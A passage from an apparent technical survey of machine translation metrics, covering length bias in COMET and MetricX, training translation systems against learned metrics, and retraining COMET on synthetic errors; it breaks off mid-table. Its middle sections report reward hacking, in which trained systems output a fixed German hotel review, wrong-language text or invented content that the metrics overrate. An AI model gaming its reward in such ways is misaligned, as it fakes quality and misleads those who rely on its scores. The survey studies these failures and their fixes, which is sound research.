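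Languages differ in how much text they need for the same content, which might explain the metric's length preferences. Zhang and colleagues compared each language's usual expansion in translation with the metric's preference for shorter texts. They found no consistent relationship, though ten languages are too few to rule out a modest one.

The experiment also depends on the two translations being equally good. Checking that both are valid doesn't establish this, since the shorter one may lose a nuance and the longer one may be wordy. Gemini-2.5-Flash preferred the longer translation in 58.5% of the same pairs. It may have a bias of its own, or it may have detected small omissions that the learned metrics missed.

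For two equally good candidates, a 54% preference means the shorter one wins 54 times in 100 instead of 50. In a large pool, every short candidate has this slight advantage, so the selected translations could be shorter than the typical sample by more than expected from the pairwise preference. Zhang and colleagues warn about this for QE reranking, but they measured preferences between pairs, not the length of reranked output. The passages were also at least 200 tokens long, far longer than most single sentences.

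### Total errors and errors per word

Zhang and colleagues attribute the bias to the training data, which contain few long translations without errors. When they joined WMT segments into texts of up to 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, both human raters and MetricX gave perfect scores less often as the texts grew.

Error-free translations become rarer as texts get longer. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) reports that 30.8% of a sample of English-to-German translations from WMT 2023 had no errors marked under MQM. If errors were independent, only $0.308^5$, or about 0.3%, of passages made from five such segments would have none. The true share is higher because good segments tend to come from the same systems, but a metric's training data would still contain few long, perfect examples. The metric can then learn that a long text probably contains an error. That guess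 is reasonable for translations of different source texts but unreliable for two translations of the same sentence, because the longer one may only express the same content in more words.

The MQM formula strengthens the link between length and low scores because it adds up penalties without adjusting for length. Kocmi and colleagues give the example of a segment that loses 10 points for two major errors. Repeating both the source and its translation doubles the penalty to 20, although no sentence is translated any worse.

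The alternative is to divide the penalties by the number of words. The WMT 2023 quality estimation task used a score of this kind, which *Unify word-level and span-level tasks* (2023) describes, and so does *LQM* (2026), a more recent scheme for marking errors:

$$S = 100 - \frac{100\,P}{L}$$

Here $S$ is the LQM score, $P$ is the total penalty and $L$ is the number of words. Minor and major errors deduct 1 and 5 points, as in MQM, and critical errors deduct 25. A negative result counts as zero. The following invented translations show how the two methods differ. A and B translate different texts, while C and D are candidates for the same sentence.

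| Translation | Words | Errors | Total penalty | Penalty per word | LQM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 minor | 1 | 0.05 | 95 |
| B | 100 | 4 minor | 4 | 0.04 | 96 |
| C | 20 | 1 major | 5 | 0.25 | 75 |
| D | 25 | 1 major | 5 | 0.20 | 80 |

B's total penalty is four times A's, although B has slightly fewer errors per word. Errors per word is the fairer measure for this pair, but it is misleading for C and D, which contain the same mistake, such as a wrong year. D gets a better score per word only because it is five words longer, so a metric that divided by length would reward padding. Totals are better for choosing among candidate translations of one sentence, provided the metric doesn't also use length to predict errors.

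Kocmi and colleagues also found that raw error counts matched their annotators' overall scores better than error counts divided by segment length. People apparently don't adjust for length when they rate a segment as a whole.

The 2022 version of CometKiwi learned from DA scores, which are not sums of penalties, so summed penalties can't fully explain CometKiwi's bias. But a translation system has more chances to make a mistake on a longer source, and raters may then give lower scores. Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation*, suggest that COMET learned to associate long sources with low quality in this way. They examined nine French translations of each of 6,028 English segments. For every system, COMET-22 scores fell as source length rose (Kendall correlations of −0.26 to −0.33), but the amount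 of editing needed to produce the final human version was almost unrelated to length.

Marmonier and colleagues measured editing with TER, which divides the number of edits by the length of the reference. If longer segments have more errors in total but the same number per word, COMET scores should fall with length while TER stays level, even if COMET has learned no shortcut. The result is therefore consistent with a length bias but doesn't prove one. In any case, all candidate translations of a segment have the same source length.

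### Larger models, length normalization and references

Zhang and colleagues compared three sizes of MetricX-24 to test whether a small network might use length as a shortcut because it lacks the capacity to learn anything better. For translation from English, the smallest preferred the shorter text in 51.6% of cases, the middle one in 53.8% and the largest in 54.7%. These differences are too small to show that larger models are worse, but increasing the size clearly didn't reduce the bias. It mostly changed which languages had a bias and in which direction.

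Changing the training target had more effect. Zhang and colleagues trained a MetricX QE model to predict the density of errors instead of their total:

$$D(x,h) = \frac{R(x,h)}{|h|}, \qquad \hat R(x,h) = \hat D(x,h)\cdot |h|$$

For source $x$ and translation $h$, $R$ is the human error score, $|h|$ is the length of the translation and $D$ is the error density. Hats mark the model's predictions. After training, the second formula converts the predicted density back into a total, so the scores are comparable with those of the original model. Human error densities are distributed similarly for short and long texts, so the model is less likely to learn to associate length with errors.

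In the experiment with joined passages, this length normalization reduced the bias beyond three segments. This supports the training-data explanation, since only the target had changed. Accuracy on ordinary tests, measured by how well the metric orders translations of individual segments, changed little. It went from 58.8% to 58.9% for sentences and from 74.5% to 73.1% for passages of up to 2,000 tokens.

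Normalization is less certain to help when choosing among candidates, because it helped with long passages but most decoding experiments use single sentences. Multiplying by length can also reintroduce a preference for shorter texts. If the model predicted a density of 0.20 for both C and D, the rescaled penalties would be 4 for C and 5 for D, so C would be chosen although both contain the same error. To treat them equally, the model would have to predict a lower density for the longer candidate.

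Giving the metric a reference also reduces length bias. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test of joined passages with versions of MetricX-24 that use a reference, and the scores still fell, but less steeply. A reference shows roughly how long a good translation should be. Pseudo-references should provide a similar cue in MBR decoding, so QE reranking is probably more prone to length bias. How much the pseudo-references help depends on how the utility uses them, and with BLEU as the utility, MBR output was still too short.

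### Language models that mark fewer errors in longer texts

Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, found what looks like the opposite bias in language models prompted to mark MQM errors. The models marked fewer errors in a whole document than in its segments presented separately. The study used WMT 2024 translations in three language directions, presented as single segments, whole documents or groups of five documents. These inputs averaged 103, 507 and 2,713 tokens, counting source and translation together. The final version of the study covers six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.

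The models may stop listing errors too soon. Claude's list of errors for a document averaged about 300 tokens, while its lists for the separate segments totaled about 1,000. Domhan and Zhu point out that 99% of ordinary chatbot replies are shorter than 516 tokens, so a complete list for a long document would be unusually long for such a model.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they make different comparisons. Suppose a model wrongly marks one error in each of five segments when it sees them separately, and three errors when it sees them together. Zhang and colleagues compare the joined passage with the first segment alone, so they would see errors rise from one to three. Domhan and Zhu compare it with the sum of all five segments, so they would see errors fall from five to three. In the first version of Zhang and colleagues' study, two Gemini-based models deducted more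 as error-free passages got longer, which is compatible with Domhan and Zhu's result.

In comparisons of two translations, the language models don't share the learned metrics' length preference. Llama and Qwen were neutral, and Gemini-2.5-Flash favoured the longer text. The neutral results are less certain because Llama and Qwen often failed to produce a readable list of errors, especially for the longest texts, which left only 731 and 940 usable pairs. A language model used to select candidates may therefore have no length preference or may favour longer ones, depending on the model.

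Missed errors matter most when the candidates are translations of whole documents. A model that stops listing errors early can overlook the one that distinguishes two candidates, whichever is longer. With a standard prompt, DeepSeek V3 ordered 82.0% of system pairs correctly when judging single documents and 72.6% when judging groups of five. Domhan and Zhu raised these figures to 85.0% and 86.6% by showing the model the full text but asking about one sentence at a time. This method can't penalize the omission of an entire sentence, because the model is only asked about sentences that are present. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on human-marked texts of mixed lengths also made its error counts more stable and doesn't have this limitation.

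Learned QE metrics have a more basic problem with documents, because most accept only 512 tokens for the source and translation combined. A single sentence is normally well below that limit. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025) found that reranking worked about equally well for sources of up to 256 tokens. The gains shrank rapidly for longer sources, though reranking with most metrics still improved on the baseline at the greatest length tested.

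## What training against a metric reveals

MBR decoding and QE reranking leave the translation system unchanged and choose among the translations it produces. Developers can also train the system with a metric's score as the reward, so that high-scoring translations become more probable. If the reward rises while the translations get worse, researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking, and the translations show what the metric overrates.

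### From a rare fault to a common one

Suppose that one output in a thousand is in the wrong language and that the metric scores these outputs above every correct translation. A decoder that picks the best of eight samples returns the wrong language for $1-0.999^8$ of sentences, or 0.8%, however many texts it translates. Now suppose that developers train the system to reproduce its best-scoring samples, and repeat this in rounds. If the system reproduces them perfectly and $p_t$ is the share of wrong-language outputs before round $t$, the share after it is

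$$p_{t+1} = 1-(1-p_t)^8$$

The share climbs from 0.1% to 0.8%, 6%, 40% and 98% over four rounds. Real training is slower because a system only partly adopts its best samples in each round.

Each round also samples from the updated system, so training can gradually reach text that the original system would almost never have sampled.

### Training on BLEURT and on COMET

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained small Transformer systems in the usual way and then continued with minimum risk training (MRT) on one metric at a time. They covered six directions, to and from English with German, Chinese and Finnish. MRT lowers the expected loss, or risk:

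$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)} \; \sum_{\hat y \in \mathcal{Y}(x)} P(\hat y \mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\hat y, y)$$

$x$ is a source sentence, $y$ is its human reference, and $\mathcal{Y}(x)$ is the set of candidate translations, here 12 from beam search. $P$ is the probability that the system with parameters $\theta$ gives to candidate $\hat y$. The loss $\Delta$ is high when the metric score is low. Training changes $\theta$ to move probability from candidates with high losses to those with low losses. MRT uses human references here, so noisy pseudo-references can't explain its results.

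The six metrics were BLEU, BERTScore (which matches words by their vectors), BARTScore (which uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text) and three learned metrics: BLEURT, UniTE and an early COMET model trained on MQM ratings. The table shows how scores had changed when the training metric peaked. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score turned negative.

| Direction | Trained on BLEURT: BLEURT | BLEU | COMET | Trained on COMET: COMET | BLEU | BLEURT |
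|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | +15.0% | −100.0% | −435.0% | +13.4% | −14.8% | +1.7% |
| English–Chinese | +29.0% | −96.8% | −349.4% | +7.0% | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| English–Finnish | +2.2% | −51.2% | −8.0% | +2.0% | −12.2% | +0.1% |
| German–English | +0.4% | −1.3% | +2.6% | +7.4% | −5.1% | +0.3% |
| Chinese–English | +1.7% | −7.1% | +12.0% | +16.5% | −7.1% | +0.8% |
| Finnish–English | +0.3% | −3.7% | +1.0% | +1.5% | −2.6% | +0.1% |

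Training on BLEURT ruined translation into German and Chinese and damaged translation into Finnish. Into English it did little harm, and COMET even rose.

### A hotel review for every source

The English-to-German system had largely stopped translating. Its most frequent output was a German hotel review that begins "Lage vom Hotel war grundsätzlich bestens" (roughly, "location of the hotel was basically excellent") and calls the staff "hilfehilfsbereit", a nonsense word like "helphelpful". It produced this review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and a version that differed by one capital letter for another 386.

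BLEURT gives the hotel review 0.869 against the reference "123", 0.897 against "a" and 0.834 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation because it scores well against any reference. These three references are artificial, and none is in German. The training result is better evidence, since the average BLEURT score rose by 15% even though many of the outputs were hotel reviews.

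This fault is more basic than deducting too little for a wrong year, because BLEURT's score for the hotel review hardly depends on the reference. MBR decoding would probably not expose it, since an ordinary system would almost never sample a hotel review as the translation of a news sentence.

Yan and colleagues trace the review to the training data. The English–German corpus contains many similar hotel reviews, with sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable", so the system can easily generate another. They suggest that BLEURT overrates such text because its own training data come from related corpora. Their explanation of why the system generates the review is convincing, but their explanation of BLEURT's scores is a conjecture, because they did not retrain the metric without these sentences. They also don't explain the failure in Chinese, where the translation system was trained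 on a different corpus.

Training on BARTScore cut BLEU by at least 98% in five of the six translation directions, and the German-to-English system's most frequent output was "Mallorca!" repeated many times. The researchers attribute this to the metric's design, because a metric that scores text by the probability a language model assigns it will tend to give high scores to text that is easy to generate, such as repetition.

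Training on COMET caused no collapse. BLEU fell by 3% to 15%, which could reflect freer wording, and BLEURT rose slightly. COMET's use of the source probably doesn't explain the lack of collapse, because training on a version of UniTE that uses only the translation and the reference caused no collapse either.

Training from these starting systems exposed no such fault in COMET, but COMET may still have one. UniTE scores rose along with COMET scores in most directions, but both metrics use the encoder XLM-RoBERTa, and Yan and colleagues found that metrics built on the same pretrained network tend to move together. The average scores would also hardly change if a system got a few more years or names wrong.

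Adding a second metric to the reward prevented the hotel reviews. When Yan and colleagues trained on BLEURT together with either BERTScore or COMET, the outputs became as varied as the human references. BERTScore and COMET therefore don't share the fault in BLEURT that led to the universal translation.

### Rising QE scores and falling quality

In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) used QE metrics as rewards, so training needed only source texts. In each round, they sampled eight translations for each of 1,024 sources, kept the one with the highest QE score and trained the system on the kept translations. This is the procedure in the calculation above. They ran 10 rounds with the language model LLaMA-2-7B and 20 with NLLB-200-1.3B, a multilingual translation model.

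With a version of COMET-QE trained on DA scores, the reward rose while BLEURT fell in three of four settings, because the metric scored some wrong translations above correct ones. For one Chinese heading, it gave 2.84 to the correct translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", but 5.60 to a version that added five invented rules, such as never drinking alone, and 4.58 to a German translation, although the required language was English. Length and language errors stayed rare for much of the training and then rose sharply, much as in the calculation.

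The worst case was NLLB on four directions with little training data. The table gives scores before and after training on COMET-QE alone. The last column shows BLEURT when He and colleagues also rejected outputs in the wrong language or with a length out of proportion to the source.

| Direction | COMET-22 | BLEURT | BLEURT with both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Ukrainian | 83.1 → 85.2 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 71.3 |
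| Ukrainian–English | 71.1 → 64.7 | 62.7 → 33.2 | 67.0 |
| Ukrainian–Czech | 73.2 → 70.5 | 61.5 → 29.7 | 70.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 57.3 → 73.8 | 43.4 → 30.1 | 55.1 |
| Average | 71.2 → 73.6 | 59.4 → 41.4 | 65.9 |

The average COMET-22 score rose by 2.4 points while BLEURT fell by 18, even though COMET-22 was not the reward and used a human reference. When He and colleagues inspected the outputs, they found severe wrong-language errors. Most of the rise came from Czech to Ukrainian, where the faulty system scored 73.8 on COMET-22 and the system trained with the checks scored 72.0. COMET-22 also fell in the two other directions where BLEURT fell, but by far less. He and colleagues suspect that COMET-22, like the related metric, doesn't penalize output in the wrong language enough.

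BLEURT is a reasonable measure here, despite the hotel reviews, because nobody trained on it in this case. The success of the two simple checks also supports its scores. With them, average BLEURT ended 6.6 points above its starting value, so length and language errors must have caused most of the damage.

The result also depended on the translation system. With the same reward and the same four directions, LLaMA-2-7B gained 11.0 BLEURT points without the checks and 10.9 with them. A researcher who tested only LLaMA-2-7B might have concluded that COMET-QE was a safe reward for these languages.

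Professional translators compared LLaMA's translations between English and Chinese from before and after training with the checks. They judged the later output to be at least as good in 92.5% of cases into Chinese and 87.3% into English. QE rewards can therefore improve translation when separate checks catch the worst errors, although these checks don't detect invented content of ordinary length.

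### MetricX-24 as a reward

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, found similar faults in a newer metric. They used MetricX-24 without a reference to train language models on translation directions in which the models were weak. Their training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of $G$ translations for each source, here eight, and compares their rewards:

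$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes a translation with reward $r_k$ more probable if its advantage $A_k$ is positive and less probable if $A_k$ is negative. Only differences within the group matter, as in decoding.

The paper prints examples of faulty output with their MetricX-24 scores. The table shows them as error scores, so lower is better.

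| Source and required language | Wrong language | Added content | Source reworded, not translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety in gymnastics, Chinese | 2.36 (Korean) | 2.05 | 3.08 |
| Drug-resistant tuberculosis, Spanish | 1.85 (Portuguese) | 3.11 | – |
| Dinosaur feathers, Polish | 3.52 (Slovak) | 3.17 | – |
| Origin of a doorbell company, Chinese | 3.59 (Japanese) | 3.70 | 0.66 |
| Workers and their superiors, German | 0.35 (Italian) | 0.29 | 0.37 |

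Every MetricX-24 score is below 5, the MQM penalty for one major error. In the doorbell source, the founder started the company because he couldn't hear his doorbell from his garage workshop. In the Chinese version with added content, the company originally used doorbells to attract customers. That version scores 3.70, while an English paraphrase of the English source scores only 0.66. Liu and colleagues used xCOMET for comparison, not as the reward. It gave the Korean gymnastics translation 97.9 out of 100 and the Chinese one with added content 81.1.

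These examples have no correct translations for comparison, so they show that the penalties are low but not that faulty translations outscore good ones. The training results show this. Liu and colleagues trained the multilingual model LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca on MetricX-24 alone, then added a language check, and finally a word-alignment score. They call the full method WALAR. The language check gives the worst possible reward to output in the wrong language. The word-alignment score matches words of similar meaning in the source and translation. It falls when words in the translation have no match, which suggests additions, or when words in the source have no match, which suggests omissions.

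The table combines the results for 1,414 translation directions from and into seven languages. spBLEU is BLEU computed on word pieces. The evaluation gives any output in the wrong language the lowest xCOMET score.

| Reward | Output in wrong language | spBLEU, from / into the seven | xCOMET, from / into the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.7% | 15.7 / 18.8 | 65.7 / 69.5 |
| MetricX-24 | 92.4% | 1.5 / 3.3 | near 0 |
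| MetricX-24, language check | 4.0% | 12.4 / 13.7 | 70.8 / 73.0 |
| MetricX-24, language check, word alignment | 4.4% | 18.1 / 20.9 | 70.3 / 72.4 |

When trained on MetricX-24 alone, the model nearly always wrote in the wrong language, and in some translation directions it copied the source. Fixed tests had already shown that learned metrics score copied sources too high. Training showed that MetricX-24 also favoured output in the wrong language. One likely reason is that the model was weak in the target languages and could write better sentences in others. MetricX-24 rewarded the better sentences and penalised the wrong language too little.

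The evidence on added content is less clear. With only the language check, spBLEU fell below its value before training while xCOMET rose. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to added content, and including the word-alignment score raised spBLEU by six to seven points. When they increased the weight of that score from 0 to 20, spBLEU rose from 12.9 to 19.7, while xCOMET fell from 73.6 to 72.5 and the MetricX-24 score also got slightly worse. Either both learned metrics failed to penalize additions, or the word-alignment score led the model to translate more literally, which matches references better.

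Output length doesn't settle the question. Outputs averaged 83 tokens before training, against 62 for the references, so they were already too long. The average was 79 after training with the language check and 65 with both additions. Training on MetricX-24 alone gave an average of 40 tokens, but that isn't a clear sign of omissions either, since some languages need fewer tokens than others.

Human raters compared the full method only with the model before training. They preferred WALAR's translation in 42% of cases from Azerbaijani to Portuguese and 51% from English to Kannada, with ties in 34% and 39%. So the full method did improve translation, but the human evaluation also doesn't show whether word alignment helped.

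Liu and colleagues also report a failure involving the format of the metric's input. In an early experiment, the very small model Qwen2.5-0.5B learned to write its translation twice, and after training it did so in every output. The larger models never did this. MetricX-24 takes the source, translation and reference as one joined text, so the researchers believe the metric treated the second copy as a perfectly matching reference.

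### Other training experiments

In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) saw added content with a different kind of reward. They trained a reward model to distinguish GPT-4o's subtitle translations from those of the weaker model they wanted to improve, and it reached 99.5% accuracy. When they trained the weaker model on this reward, it began to translate lines that were not in the source. The reward kept rising, while GPT-4o's scores for the translations first improved and then declined. Translation length showed no significant abnormality, so a length check would probably have missed the problem. Li and colleagues blame the reward model's training data, which contained only the weaker model's early output. That explanation could also apply to COMET and MetricX, because they learned from ordinary translations rather than from the output of systems trained against them.

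When a metric penalizes an error only weakly, a second reward can outweigh the penalty. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) rewarded English-to-Japanese translations for their BLEURT score and for being easy to read. A small Llama model eventually stopped using Japanese characters and wrote simple English, which the readability formula scored highly. One English output scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT, compared with 0.40 and 0.69 for a Japanese translation. The readability reward drove this failure, so the result is only indirect evidence about BLEURT.

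Other experiments found no collapse. In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on CometKiwi for translation between English and Chinese. Its CometKiwi score for translation into Chinese rose from 52.1 to 69.8, just above the 69.0 of a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters. Its BLEU score rose from 15.9 to 24.3, but the larger model reached 39.3. Training clearly improved the small model, but its match with the larger model on CometKiwi probably overstates its quality.

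In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) improved NLLB's chrF++ scores in all 13 languages they tested. Half of their reward came from CometKiwi and half from LaBSE, which measures how similar the source and translation are in meaning. The reward had an obvious flaw, since copying the source would get LaBSE's maximum score, but the model did not learn to copy. They trained briefly and updated only a small set of added weights, which may have helped.

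Training can also collapse for reasons other than how the metric scores translations. In longer runs by Garcia-Estrada and colleagues, the Tibetan system's chrF++ score fell below 2. They explain that all samples had begun to receive nearly equal rewards, so the standard deviation in the GRPO formula was close to zero, and dividing by it turned tiny differences in reward into large updates. They suspect reward hacking only for Yoruba with the larger NLLB model, where chrF++ rose by 0.12 and COMET-22 fell by 0.006, but these changes are too small to be strong evidence.

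### Decoding and training compared

| Fault | Exposed by decoding | Exposed by training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers and names | COMET | not counted |
| Wrong language | CometKiwi | COMET-QE, MetricX-24 |
| Added content | not counted separately | COMET-QE, MetricX-24 |
| Source repeated or reworded | no case | MetricX-24 |
| Same text for every source | no case | BLEURT |
| Translation written twice | no case | MetricX-24 |

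Output in the wrong language is the clearest fault that appears under both methods. In decoding, it required a weak system and a large pool, as in the Icelandic example, but in training it spread to most of the output. The faults in the last two rows probably appear only with training, because an ordinary system would almost never sample such texts.

Wrong numbers may behave the opposite way. COMET deducts a little for a wrong year, so a candidate with one is chosen in decoding only when its wording happens to be better. Over thousands of training sentences, these accidents should mostly cancel out unless wrong years regularly accompany better wording.

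The same reasoning applies when a metric can't tell good translations from bad. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng et al., 2026) paired expert translations of Chinese and English texts full of idioms and slang with a weaker model's output. The largest CometKiwi model ranked the expert translation higher in only 46.7% of pairs, about the same as random scoring (44.7%). If its rankings are random on such texts, training on it should neither improve the translation of idioms nor cause a visible collapse. Training is therefore best at exposing errors that a metric rewards. Errors that the metric overlooks are easier to find by decoding or by changing single details.

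## Retraining COMET on artificial errors

An obvious fix for a metric that deducts too little for a wrong year is to train it on translations with wrong years and low ratings. Amrhein and Sennrich tried this with COMET-DA, whose sensitivity they had measured, but it only partly worked. Later developers generated more realistic errors, added information about word overlap, and eventually redesigned the network.

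### 61,000 damaged translations

The retraining used about 640,000 original ratings, collected at WMT from 2017 to 2019. A script made a damaged copy of every machine translation between German and English that contained a number or a name. As in the sensitivity analysis, it added, deleted or replaced one digit or letter, or replaced a whole number. This gave about 61,000 synthetic examples, just under a tenth of the combined data.

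COMET-DA learns from standardized DA scores, in which 0 is a rater's average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. To rate each synthetic example, Amrhein and Sennrich subtracted a fixed penalty from the rating of the undamaged translation, regardless of the kind of damage. They trained three models, with penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

The table shows how the average deductions changed in MBR decoding. The last two columns give German to English first and English to German second.

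| Penalty in training | Numbers | Names | Nouns | One digit replaced | Source copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | −0.037 | −0.068 | −0.232 | −0.024 / −0.011 | −0.593 / −1.449 |
| 0.2 | −0.047 | −0.069 | −0.219 | −0.028 / −0.015 | −0.778 / −1.513 |
| 0.5 | −0.219 | −0.198 | −0.279 | −0.152 / −0.129 | −0.471 / −1.142 |
| 0.8 | −0.393 | −0.343 | −0.337 | −0.305 / −0.264 | −0.306 / −0.852 |

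The smallest penalty had almost no effect, probably because learning it would barely have reduced COMET's training loss, which is squared error. If COMET gives a damaged translation and its original the same score, the error is lowest when that score is halfway between their ratings. Even then, a penalty of $p$ adds $p^2/4$ to the average squared error. This is 0.01 for a penalty of 0.2 and 0.16 for a penalty of 0.8, compared with a variance of about 1 in the ratings.

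With the largest penalty, the average deduction for a wrong number rose to ten times its original size and exceeded the deduction for a wrong noun. Replacing a single digit still lowered the score less than replacing a letter in a noun (0.305 against 0.394 for translation into English, 0.264 against 0.351 into German).

After retraining, the average correlation with human ratings over 18 language pairs from WMT 2020 stayed within 0.006 of the original model's. These correlations are for whole systems, so they show that retraining did little harm but not that it helped.

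### Better on artificial errors than on real ones

When Amrhein and Sennrich used the model with the largest penalty for MBR decoding, the gains were modest. F1 for numbers rose from 90.3 to 92.7 into English and from 89.1 to 90.2 into German. Beam search reaches about 96 in both directions, though the comparison may be unfair because it draws on different candidates. But chrF++ reached 93.4 into German with the same samples, so better choices were available. Into English, the retrained model scored higher than chrF++ on numbers but not higher than BLEU. F1 for names rose from 65.3 to 66.5 into English and from 54.2 to 60.5 into German.

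A tenfold deduction should have had a larger effect. By the earlier rough calculation, a translation with a wrong number would outscore an otherwise equally good one with the right number in about 0.2% of pairs, down from 40%. That calculation assumes that differences in wording affect the score as much as before. Random samples also vary more than human translations do.

The more likely problem is that the sensitivity test used new sentences but damaged them in the same way as the training examples. A wrong number in a real sample comes from a translation system and often accompanies other changes, so the F1 scores are better evidence of how well the retraining worked.

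The deductions for wrong names also suggest that the model learned to penalize the particular kinds of error it was trained on. The training examples included names with one letter changed but no names replaced entirely. With the largest penalty, the average deduction for a changed letter grew sevenfold, while the deduction for a replaced name rose only from 0.11 to 0.27.

Retraining also weakened the useful penalty for copying the source. For German to English, copying now lowered the score by 0.306, about half as much as before and less than replacing one number did (0.547). A possible reason is that a copied source contains all the right numbers and usually the right names, and retraining made the metric more sensitive to these.

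More synthetic data didn't help. Amrhein and Sennrich tried shares from 10% to 100%, and the gap between nouns and the other two categories was smallest at 10%. They explain that at higher shares the model sees fewer undamaged translations to contrast with the damaged ones.

### Why COMET overlooks numbers and names

One explanation is that wrong numbers and names are too rare in the training data. The retraining partly supports this, since adding examples raised the deductions. But the model with a penalty of 0.2 was trained on just as many examples and barely changed, so adding examples is not enough on its own.

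Raters may also have missed such errors. The original ratings stayed in the training data, so COMET would have kept learning to ignore any wrong numbers the raters had overlooked. Amrhein and Sennrich didn't check how often this happened. Better ratings alone didn't solve the problem. With human references, COMET-MQM, which was trained on professional MQM ratings, chose wrong numbers about as often as COMET-DA for translations into English and more often for translations into German.

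Neither explanation accounts for the low deduction for a replaced digit. The script chose among the kinds of damage at random and gave them all the same penalty, yet the deduction was still smaller for replacing a digit than for adding or deleting one. Changes to letters in names show no such pattern. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that XLM-RoBERTa, COMET's pretrained encoder, represents different numbers with very similar vectors and that later training can't easily separate them. They cite a 2020 study by Lin and colleagues in which pretrained language models were bad at guessing numbers, such as how many legs a bird has. This is indirect evidence, because a network could lack that knowledge and still represent "two" and "four" differently. A replaced digit may also be harder to detect because the result can look plausible. An extra digit can turn a year into 19870, which looks wrong on its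 own, while 1980 is wrong only in comparison with the source or reference.

COMET's design could also lose the detail, because it encodes each text separately and then averages all the token vectors into one. *The Inside Story* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence by comparing the single-network COMET-22 with UniTE, which encodes the translation together with the source, the reference or both. Rei and colleagues trained their own UniTE on the ratings used for COMET. Both metrics use XLM-RoBERTa and agree with human ratings about equally well.

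The study used attribution methods, which estimate how much each token in the translation influenced the score. For COMET, the best method compared the vector of each translation token with those of the reference tokens and kept the highest similarity. For UniTE, the best method combined attention weights with gradients. Attention weights show how strongly the network links one token to another, and gradients show how much the output would react to a small change. If a metric detects an error, these methods should highlight the words containing it.

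COMET and UniTE were almost equally accurate at highlighting ordinary errors marked by professional translators. COMET's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.679, and UniTE's was 0.693 when it used both source and reference. Random highlighting would score 0.5, and a score of 1 means every wrong word ranks above every correct one. Rei and colleagues then inserted 2,609 serious errors into correct English translations of Chinese texts. COMET's highlighting was less accurate than UniTE's on negation, names and numbers. The researchers suggest that COMET can't easily detect local mismatches because it encodes each text separately, so it may represent features such as numbers similarly in different sentences.

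The two metrics used the same pretrained encoder and ratings, so neither the encoder nor the ratings can fully explain the difference. This suggests that the separate encoding contributes to it. But the best method for COMET uses token vectors from before the averaging step, so the weakness on numbers is already present before COMET reduces each text to one vector. Averaging may lose further detail, but Rei and colleagues did not test that step.

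They also compared token vectors in the same way for XLM-RoBERTa before any training on ratings. Its AUC was 0.664, only slightly below COMET's 0.679, so training on about a million ratings had raised it little. This fits the suspicion that later training can't easily undo what the encoder learned first, although both figures are for ordinary errors, not numbers in particular.

This evidence is all about highlighting, and the best method differed between the two metrics, so the case against separate encoding is plausible but not proven. Rare examples, lenient ratings and similar vectors could all contribute to the weakness.

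### SMAUG and more realistic errors

The serious errors in that study came from SMAUG, a program that Alves, Rei and colleagues (2022) describe in *Robust MT evaluation with Sentence-level Multilingual Augmentation*. It inserts five kinds of error into otherwise good sentences. A language model generates most of the replacements, so they usually fit the context.

- **Names and numbers:** SMAUG hides one name or number and has the multilingual model mT5 fill the gap. It rejects the result if mT5 restores the original or doesn't supply a name or number.
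- **Negation:** It hides a verb and has another model, Polyjuice, rewrite it so as to negate the sentence. A third model checks that the new sentence contradicts the original.
- **Insertions:** mT5 adds text at up to three random points, and at least eight words must change.
- **Deletions:** SMAUG removes the text between two punctuation marks, but never the first such stretch, because translation systems seldom omit the beginning.

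Alves and colleagues used SMAUG to build a challenge set of 632 examples in three language directions and checked each one by hand. The incorrect translation is a copy of the reference with one error, and the good translation is a machine translation worded differently from the reference. Like the harder ACES tests, this design disadvantages metrics that reward overlap with the reference.

BLEURT-20 and COMET-20 did fairly well on negation, insertions and deletions but poorly on names and numbers. The metrics submitted to WMT in 2022 did much better, but numbers remained the hardest category for the reference-based ones. QE metrics did better than them on all five kinds of error.

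The study also measured the score difference in the pairs that a metric ordered correctly. Metrics that ordered more pairs correctly tended to produce larger differences, with a correlation of 0.89.

### Adding word overlap

String metrics such as BLEU and chrF penalize wrong numbers fairly heavily, so their scores might compensate for COMET's weakness. Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023), in *BLEU Meets COMET*, tried three ways of combining them with COMET. They took a weighted average of the three scores, with 93% of the weight on COMET. They gave the BLEU and chrF scores to COMET's regression layers as extra input. They also tagged each word piece in the translation "OK" or "BAD", depending on whether it matched the reference, and gave COMET the tags. For comparison, they retrained COMET on data in which 40% of the examples were SMAUG errors in names and numbers.

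The table shows the share of pairs that each version ordered correctly. The last column is the weighted ACES total.

| Version of COMET | DEMETR, all errors | ACES addition | ACES omission | ACES mistranslation | ACES untranslated | ACES total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93.7% | 67% | 85% | 59% | 85% | 9.8 |
| Average with BLEU and chrF | 95.1% | 68% | 91% | 61% | 95% | 9.8 |
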